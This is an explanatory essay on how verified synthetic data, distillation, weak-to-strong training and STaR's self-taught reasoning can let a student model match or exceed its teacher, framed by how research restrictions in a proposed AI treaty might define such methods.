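# Verified synthetic data that lets a student model exceed its teacher, and how research restrictions should define it

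## Teachers, students and verifiers

Synthetic data is training data that a machine produced. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, at first learned almost entirely from text and worked answers that people had written. Writing by people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly train models on examples that other models write, as Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues describe in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024). The model or program whose outputs become training data is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. The two may be separate systems, such as a large commercial model and a small one that a developer wants to improve cheaply. They may also be two versions of the same model, with the later version learning from the earlier one's answers.

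A student model that only copies its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it. Its training data includes the teacher's mistakes, and nothing marks them as mistakes. This is imitation data, meaning synthetic data that nobody has checked independently. How much it helps depends on the teacher. In an experiment in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), models that trained on high-quality synthetic data before a fixed amount of real data did better than models that trained only on the real data. Models that started with low-quality synthetic data did worse than those trained only on the real data, and the real data that followed did not repair the harm. The damage can build up over repeated rounds of copying, which researchers call model collapse.

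A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a generated answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Verified data is synthetic data that developers keep only because a verifier accepted it. A student trained on this data learns from the teacher's successes without most of its failures. The verifier adds information that the teacher's outputs did not contain, namely which of them were right.

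The difference matters for proposals to limit AI by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting training computation). It also proposes restricting research, because capabilities could keep rising through better methods if only computing power were capped. Better data may account for a large part of that rise. In the small-scale experiment reported in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, newer datasets made training 12.0 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs, but the experiment excluded synthetic data.

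### Why checking can be easier than finding

Filtering is worthwhile only if checking an answer takes less work than producing a good one, which is often the case. A sudoku can take an hour to solve because the solver has to try many digits against the constraints, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. Wei opens *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* with this example.

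Factoring whole numbers is the usual formal example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. In an illustration from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem*, finding the two smaller numbers whose product is 13,717,421 takes a long search, but checking that 3607 and 3803 are correct takes one multiplication on a pocket calculator. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Factorization of RSA-250*, report that factoring a 250-digit number took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. Checking their result still takes one multiplication. The check works regardless of where the factors came from. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of a larger number, found with the AI model Claude, and a reader who distrusts AI can still check them by multiplying.

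Nobody has proved that any problem with quickly checkable solutions requires a long search to solve. Whether such a problem exists is the open question known as P versus NP. Training only requires that, in practice, solutions be easier to check than to find.

For some tasks, checking is no easier than doing, or is harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test (both examples are Wei's). Factual recall is a disputed case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier work that found no gap between checking and doing when the model Qwen-2 answered a standard set of factual questions, but resists the conclusion that facts lack one in general. Preparation can also create a gap. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, but someone first had to do the harder work of producing the key.

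Learning to solve problems may not teach a model to check its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training that improved a model's answers did not naturally improve its judgement of those answers, even on the same task. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that models could also learn to recognise correct solutions while remaining unable to produce them. The solutions in its experiments were Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start.

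Developers therefore usually look for a check outside the model. In rough order, from most to least reliable, the options are:

1. Proof checkers and exact calculation: every step must follow mechanically, as in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs.
2. Answer keys: the final answer must match a known one, whatever the reasoning behind it.
3. Test suites: a program must give the right output on a chosen set of inputs.
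4. Simulators: a design or action must work in a computer model of the world.
5. Judging models: another AI model must rate the answer as good.
6. The teacher's own confidence: the answer must be one that the teacher itself considers likely.

The middle of this order is debatable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas a model can reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning. But *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) stresses that a test suite's reliability depends on the quality of its tests. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts, or a right one reached by bad reasoning, is a false positive, and the student learns from it as though it were sound. Verification speed also matters. Wei's "verifier's law"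 holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and Wei's criteria for verifiability include whether a check takes seconds and whether many checks can run at once.

### The basic loop

Nearly every method of training on verified data is a version of one procedure.

1. Pose problems. Developers collect or generate problems of a kind that the verifier can handle.
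2. Sample answers. The teacher attempts each problem several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ.
3. Verify. The verifier accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. Keep. Accepted answers go into the training set, and the rest go in the bin.
5. Train. The student learns to produce answers like the ones that survived.
6. Repeat. The student takes over as teacher, and problems that defeated the earlier version may now yield an occasional success.

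Rejection sampling means generating many answers and keeping those that the verifier accepts. Its weakness, visible in step 4, is that it discards the failed answers, which also contain information.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Yue and colleagues describe it, a verifier V takes a problem x and the model's answer y and returns a reward V(x, y), which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise its expected reward, which is the average of V(x, y) over the training problems and the answers the model tends to give. In practice, each update makes accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The current version of the model generates the answers, so generation and training alternate continuously, and teacher and student are never more than a few updates apart. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing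 far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, with the clearest advances on problems whose answers are easy to verify.

### What filtering makes available

Suppose a teacher solves a particular problem in 20% of its attempts. The chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.8^16, or about 2.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%.

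If there are 1,000 problems of the same difficulty, the teacher writes 16,000 answers. About 3,200 of them are correct, and these include at least one answer to about 972 of the problems. Without a verifier, four-fifths of the training set is wrong. A perfect verifier removes all the wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones.

The 97% describes the training set, not the student. A student trained on the 3,200 correct answers must learn something from them that carries over to new problems, which it has to solve on the first attempt without a verifier. It might solve 60% of them, or 25%. If the training answers all use one narrow trick, it might hardly improve.

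Feng and colleagues measured a real case with almost the same starting figure. They trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, for five-by-five matrices. Its first guess was correct to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 20% chance of success on every matrix, at least one would have been correct in practically 100% of cases. But the candidates were the model's 50 most probable answers, which tend to resemble one another, and some matrices are presumably harder for it than others.

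When the model picked from its own 50 candidates by the probability it assigned to each, it was right 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than with its first guess. The candidates included good answers, but the model's probabilities did not reliably separate them from the bad ones. Feng and colleagues then showed that training on the unfiltered answers produced a student worse than its teacher, while training on answers selected by even an imperfect verifier could produce a better one.

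### Measuring repeated attempts: pass@k

The usual measure of what a model can reach by trying repeatedly is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard estimator. They make a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and compute

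pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The denominator counts every possible selection of k attempts from the n, and the numerator counts the selections that contain no correct answer. With four attempts of which one is correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of them miss the correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate underestimates it on average. With a rate of one in four, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.75^2, or 0.44, for two attempts. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows. For a teacher with 40 correct answers in 200 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@16 of 97.6%, and the shortcut gives 97.2%.

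Chen and colleagues applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs, using 164 programming problems they had written by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Results from a variant with further training show how much of such a gain depends on the verifier. Within 100 attempts, the variant produced a program that passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but when the researchers submitted only the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure was 44.5%.

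A teacher that scores 20% on a whole benchmark will usually leave far more problems without a correct answer than the 1 − 0.8^16 calculation suggests, because success rates vary between problems. The problems it leaves out will be the hard ones. For example, three of the Codex problems had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, with a mean of about 36%. A problem with exactly that mean rate would be solved at least once in 16 attempts 99.9% of the time. The average for the three problems is 68%, because the hardest is solved within 16 attempts only about 8% of the time.

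### Three meanings of exceeding the teacher

The statement that a student has exceeded its teacher can mean at least three things, which need different evidence:

1. The student is correct more often on a single attempt.
2. The student solves problems that the teacher fails even with many attempts.
3. The student surpasses every model and person whose work went into the data.

The most direct benefit of verified data is higher accuracy on a single attempt. The teacher in the example above already solves 972 of its 1,000 problems when given 16 tries at each and a verifier. A student that solved the same 972 on the first try would solve nothing new, but it would be much more useful, since users mostly see one answer and have no verifier of their own.

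Showing that a student solves problems its teacher can't is harder, because whether a model fails depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues compare pass@k before and after RLVR at large values of k, sometimes as high as 1,024. They concede that with an astronomically large k even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so "the teacher cannot solve this" has to mean that it did not do so within a stated, realistic number of attempts. A model can also reach the right answer by a lucky guess. To check for this, they read the reasoning behind rare successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before RLVR, the model had answered 25 of the hardest questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of these it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning.

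The established precedent for a student that surpasses all its sources comes from games. Yue and colleagues cite Go, where programs that improved through self-play surpassed human level. The rules of Go determine who won, so nobody needs to know the best move in advance. An answer key, by contrast, contains only answers that somebody already had, which limits the problems a student can practise on, though not necessarily the ones it can solve afterwards.

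## Copying a stronger model

Training on a stronger model's unchecked outputs is commonly called distillation. People usually assume that it can bring a student close to its teacher but not past it. This holds fairly well in practice, but students have surpassed their teachers in several experiments.

### How distillation works

Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models, distinguishes two senses of "distillation". In everyday use, it means training a weaker model on text from a stronger one. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. Training on the teacher's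 text gives the student only one word, probably Canberra, while training on the probabilities gives it all of these figures, which also show that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer.

Write q(k) for the teacher's probability of token k and p(k) for the student's. Training on probabilities minimises

−Σ q(k) log p(k)

at each position, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Training on text minimises −log p(u), where u is the token that the teacher actually wrote. Over enough text the two have the same optimum, a student whose probabilities equal the teacher's. But companies that sell access to a model generally keep its probabilities to themselves, and matching them token by token normally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Outsiders therefore mostly copy text.

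Either way, the student practises only on passages that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions that a novice gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is in a situation it hasn't practised and is likely to make another. Lambert borrows a result from robotics-style imitation learning. If the student errs at a rate ε per step on the teacher's passages, its total error over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². With one error per thousand tokens and a thousand-token answer, practically every token could be wrong under that bound. Training on the student's own passages reduces the bound to εL, or about one error. Lambert says this is only an analogy for language models, because their training doesn't count errors in this all-or-nothing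 way.

On-policy distillation applies the remedy. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then grades every token in it with the score

log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability).

If the student wrote a word it had given a 50% probability, and the teacher would have given that word 5%, the score is about −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is about +0.5. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, typically gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

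This grading measures only agreement with the teacher, though it can look like verification. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher, which could solve the question, gave low scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. A verifier with an answer key would have penalized the final answer and not the earlier words.

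### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other developers trained small public models on its answers, and some reported near parity. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such models more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained existing models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

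On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same imitators had barely moved from where they started, or had got worse. Gudibande and colleagues also built a narrow dataset of about 6,000 questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The scores on that test, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
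|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Narrow imitation closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it.

The broad imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge easily mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

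Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its initial training on huge amounts of text, and that a little further training mainly brings out abilities it already has. Larger starting models helped far more than extra imitation data. They also described imitators as "roughly upper-bounded by the capabilities of the target proprietary model", but their experiments didn't really test that bound, because none of the broad imitators came close enough to ChatGPT on the benchmarks for the bound to matter.

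### What students can acquire now

Students have since acquired much more, at least in mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model. The trained model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Another model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scores 86%. On-policy distillation then raised the first model's score to 70% in about 150 training steps. By extrapolation, reaching 70% by training only on teacher-written text would have taken about 2 million prompts.

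Figures from the Qwen3 developers, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, compare copying directly with reinforcement learning. A student that had already learned from teacher-written text scored 55.0% on the same problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. For a small model with a good teacher available, copying produced a higher score with about a tenth of the GPU time.

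These results contradict the 2023 study less than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would need far more data than anyone then had, and datasets have since grown. Lambert estimates that Alpaca, a well-known imitation dataset from 2023, held about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, holds about 10 billion. The starting models are also stronger. And competition mathematics is a narrow target, so a large gain there resembles the earlier success on Natural Questions.

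A teacher's score is a poor guide to how much the student will gain. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared pairs of teachers from the same family. In each pair, one teacher was a larger model trained by the same process as the student, and the other had gone through additional reinforcement learning. Students made limited gains from the larger teachers. They gained much more from the teachers with additional reinforcement learning, and also closed a larger fraction of the remaining gap.

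Li and colleagues then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its own earlier version back into it. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. It fell to the same level when they repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the student. Copying evidently moves a student towards the teacher's habits of reasoning, whether or not those habits improve the student's performance.

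On-policy distillation can also leave a student able to find fewer solutions than its teacher, even when it matches the teacher on the first attempt. The usual training objective penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but hardly at all for leaving out things the teacher might have written. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that this reduces the variety of the student's answers. When they changed the objective at positions where the teacher was uncertain, pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.05 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter student and by 1.37 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

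### Chess models that outplay their sources

The clearest counterexample to the supposed ceiling comes from chess, where the teachers were human players. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a public chess site. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were given only the written moves and results, without ratings or rules. To measure its strength, each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set at three levels.

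The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above those players, but only when the researchers set the temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses. At 1 it picks each move with the probability it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

The effect is that of a majority vote. If three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with nine such teachers it would be right 90.1% of the time. A student trained on all three teachers' answers learns how often each answer occurs. It is right 78.4% of the time if it always gives the most common answer, but only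 70% of the time, like its teachers, if it answers at random in those proportions.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a student cannot beat the best of its teachers on average if it reproduces their mixture exactly and samples from it at temperature 1, provided all the teachers answer the same range of questions equally often. They also proved that at low temperature a student can beat even a single teacher, if that teacher's mistakes are random. In the chess games, the benefit of low temperature was concentrated in a small number of positions, presumably those in which a weak player may blunder but most weak players don't.

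These two chess models are more accurate on a single attempt, and they surpass every person whose games went into the data. There is no evidence that they find moves their sources never would. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the effect as "just denoising of errors".

The effect disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' third model, which was trained on players rated up to 1500 and did not exceed that rating. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in this dataset than in the two from weaker players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. On this account, the better players' remaining errors are shared.

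### When the teachers share their errors

The gain from voting in the example depends on the teachers making errors independently. If all three are wrong on the same 30% of questions, the majority is right 70% of the time and voting adds nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose exactly two of the three teachers are wrong on 45% of the questions, with each pair equally common, and all three are right on the rest. Each teacher is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 55% of the time.

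Adding teachers doesn't help much if their answers are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which N correlated voters are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. At a correlation of 0.3, fifteen voters are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 3.4.

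Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one-third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a legal benchmark, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since the vote included weaker models. Still, on about 14% of the questions, the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer.

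A student can also exceed its teachers when they know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on paragraphs about a fictional world written by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model got over 80% of the facts right, because their wrong answers varied while the right one recurred. If experts write mostly about what they know, the student can also learn each one's speciality, even where non-experts share a misconception. A student that learns one fact from one expert and a related fact from another may combine them to answer a question that neither expert could. This would meet the most demanding test, solving problems that every source fails, though the questions in this experiment took only two steps.

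Developers already merge specialist models into one. KAT-Coder-V2, for example, combines five coding experts by on-policy distillation, according to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026). A student that only matched each expert in that expert's field would outscore each of the five on a test that covered every field.

### Born-again networks

A student can sometimes beat a single teacher of the same size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers as teachers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, then trained new networks of the same design on the teachers' output probabilities alone. The error rate fell from 18.25% to 16.95% for the smallest of four networks and from 16.87% to 16.00% for the largest.

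The result is less of an exception than it looks. Furlanello and colleagues note that the teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures. The students trained on the same pictures, so the teachers' top choices were in effect the correct labels, with added information about the teachers' confidence. In language modelling, where the teachers fitted their training data far less well, the students improved only when they were also trained on the true text. On the easier CIFAR-10 image collection, some students did slightly worse than their teachers.

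The gains were in single-attempt accuracy and levelled off after a few generations. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that combining several generations of born-again networks worked less well than combining networks trained independently. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reported that a student predicted forces between atoms with about 10% less error than its equal-sized teacher, but that student also trained on the true values.

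### Weak teachers with strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the usual arrangement and had weak models teach strong ones. The work came from OpenAI, and its purpose was to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

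(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much older model, typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10%.

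The students beat their teachers on single attempts. Burns and colleagues explain the gain as the weak labels drawing out what the strong model had already learned from its initial training, which included a great deal of human work. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the students surpassed everyone whose work went into them, and it did not test whether they could solve problems that their teachers would fail even in many attempts. The students also copied some of their teachers' errors, and when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which the student's gain roughly equals its remaining disagreement with the teacher, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain nothing.

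### How firm the limit is

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that copies its teachers perfectly and gives answers in the same proportions cannot outperform them. The counterexamples all depart from those conditions. The chess models always chose the most common move, Abreu's experts wrote about different subjects, and GPT-4 copied GPT-2-level mistakes poorly because it was already more capable.

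A developer probably could not repeat any of these gains indefinitely. Voting removes scattered errors but leaves shared ones. Weak labels can only draw out knowledge the student already has. If every teacher gives the same wrong answer and the student has no reason to doubt it, imitation data cannot show that it is wrong.

Some newer methods try to push a student past its teacher deliberately. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) exaggerates the difference between the teacher and an earlier reference model. In the version that *ErrOPD* (2026) sets out, the reference is the student's own starting point, and the score for each token becomes

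(log T − log S) + (λ − 1)(log T − log B),

where T, S and B are the probabilities that the teacher, the student and the student's starting version give to the token. With λ at 1 this is ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and the starting version gives the better one 20% and the teacher gives it 40%. At the default λ of 1.25, training pushes the student towards about 46%. *Learning beyond Teacher* found that values above 1 consistently beat ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and coding. But several of its teachers were themselves products of reinforcement learning, so the student was extending a direction that reward-based training had already found. If the teacher had moved the wrong way, the same formula would carry the student further wrong.

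The developers of the strongest models have no better model to copy. Lambert describes an alternative in which a model learns from its own answers after receiving a hint. The company Cursor used this method for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judging model checked the student's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The student then learned to write what it would have written with the hint. The improvement depends on the judge noticing the bug, so this method includes a check that plain copying lacks.

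The limit set by the teacher's ability matters less for developers behind the leaders, because the teacher is still far ahead of their models. Copying can also pass on abilities that the teacher gained with the help of a verifier. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the teachers worth copying were those that had undergone further reinforcement learning, and their students gained part of the benefit without any reinforcement learning of their own.

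## STaR: learning from one's own correct answers

A model can learn from its own attempts, without a stronger model to copy, if a verifier can pick out the successful ones. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, used an answer key as the verifier to keep the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. The teacher is therefore an earlier version of the student.

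Language models often answer more accurately when they write intermediate steps first. In 2022, researchers usually got them to do this in one of two ways. Training a model on reasoning written by people took thousands of explanations, which were expensive. Showing it a few worked examples avoided this expense, but was usually less accurate than training it on a large set of answers without reasoning. STaR needs only a few worked examples and a long list of questions with answers.

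### The algorithm

1. Start with a pretrained model M, a dataset of questions with their correct answers, and about ten worked examples that include reasoning.
2. Put the worked examples in front of each question. The model tends to continue the pattern, so it writes reasoning and then an answer. This is few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.
3. Compare each answer with the key. Keep the reasoning if the answer matches.
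4. For each question the model got wrong, show it the question again with the right answer marked, and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep the result if it ends in the marked answer, but delete the hint, as if the model had got there unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
5. Fine-tune M (that is, train it further) on everything kept in steps 3 and 4.
6. Return to step 2 with the new model as teacher, and stop when accuracy levels off.

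Without step 4, a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training set, and progress ends once the model stops solving new questions. Step 5 starts from the original M every time, so only data carries over from one version to the next. The restart is meant to avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers.

### One question through two rounds

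One question asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The options are reproduce, bark, do many things, clone and jump up. The untrained model got this wrong, so step 3 discarded its reasoning. When "bark" was marked as correct, the model wrote that the answer must be a way for dogs to communicate, and that dogs bark to communicate with each other. This reasoning ends in the marked answer, so it goes into the training set without the hint.

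In the second round, the newly trained model gets the same question without a hint. If it now chooses "bark", its own reasoning replaces the hinted version. If it fails again, it gets the hint again.

The filter checks only the final answer. Another question asks where an American town is likely to have its courthouse, and the answer marked correct is the centre of town. The model generated the rationalization that the capital city is where a state has its capital, so the answer is the centre of town. This rationalization also passes the filter, and the student trains on it.

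### Why this approximates a policy gradient

Let p(r, a | x) be the probability that the model, given question x, writes reasoning r and answer a. The reward is 1 if a matches the key's answer y and 0 if not. The expected total reward is

J = Σ E[1(a = y)],

summed over the questions, which is just the number of questions the model can expect to get right. To raise J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases J fastest. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient works out as

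∇J = Σ E[1(a = y) ∇log p(r, a | x)].

Reinforcement learning methods that follow this formula are called policy gradient methods. The formula multiplies a wrong attempt by zero, so it contributes nothing. A right attempt contributes ∇log p(r, a | x), which is the same step that ordinary fine-tuning takes to make text more probable. Discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest therefore estimates ∇J.

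STaR roughly approximates a policy gradient. It uses the model's most probable attempt at each question instead of sampling at random, which reduces noise but leaves less likely lines of reasoning unexplored. It then trains for many steps on one batch of answers, so the later steps use data from an outdated version of the model. Rationalization departs further from the policy gradient, because the model writes the reasoning after seeing the correct answer.

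### Results

The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. The simplest task was adding two numbers of up to five digits while writing out each carry. From worked examples alone, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round with rationalization raised two-digit accuracy to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly on sums of one length until it had mastered the next shorter length.

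The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life (the dog question is one), and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
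| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, where people score 89%, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, a model about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the accuracy achieved by training on answers alone, but the model still failed nine problems in ten.

Rationalization's contribution varied with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, it added 3.7 points in the runs shown in the table, which kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. In runs without those examples, it added 9 points, raising accuracy from 60.9% to 69.9%. The 60.9% is hardly better than fine-tuning on answers alone, so the filter did little by itself in those runs. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points in a run that also had ten more rounds.

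The reasoning seems to have improved somewhat. Crowd workers compared explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher. They also preferred STaR's explanations to ones written by people, but this is weak evidence that STaR's were good, because the human explanations came from a dataset in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times.

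These are all gains in single-attempt accuracy. The addition result comes closest to showing a student that solves problems its teacher could not, because GPT-J started near zero on the longer sums. But Zelikman and colleagues did not measure how often the original GPT-J would have succeeded with many attempts, and some of the training data came from attempts in which the model was given the answer.

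### Where the method fails

The first round has to produce some correct answers through sound reasoning, so the starting model must do better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on addition.

Tasks with easily guessed answers cause the opposite problem, because too much bad reasoning passes the filter. A random guess is right 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA, and crude cues such as similarity of meaning raise this to about 30%. On yes-or-no questions, half of random guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such tasks.

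STaR also tested sampling more attempts at a higher temperature in place of rationalization. This produced consistently worse models than training without either method. The higher temperature led to more correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, and the written reasoning eventually became meaningless.

When the model solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer steps than the human solution, it had usually made mistakes and still reached the right answer, which is a false positive. But a short solution can also be valid. One problem described a van carrying 180 bottles of three kinds and asked how many the first house gets if it receives half of each. The model divided 180 by two, whereas the human solution works through each kind separately in seven steps.

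### What people supply

In STaR, GPT-J generates the reasoning, but people wrote the questions and determined the answers in CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. They also wrote the ten or so worked examples and most of the text GPT-J was pretrained on.

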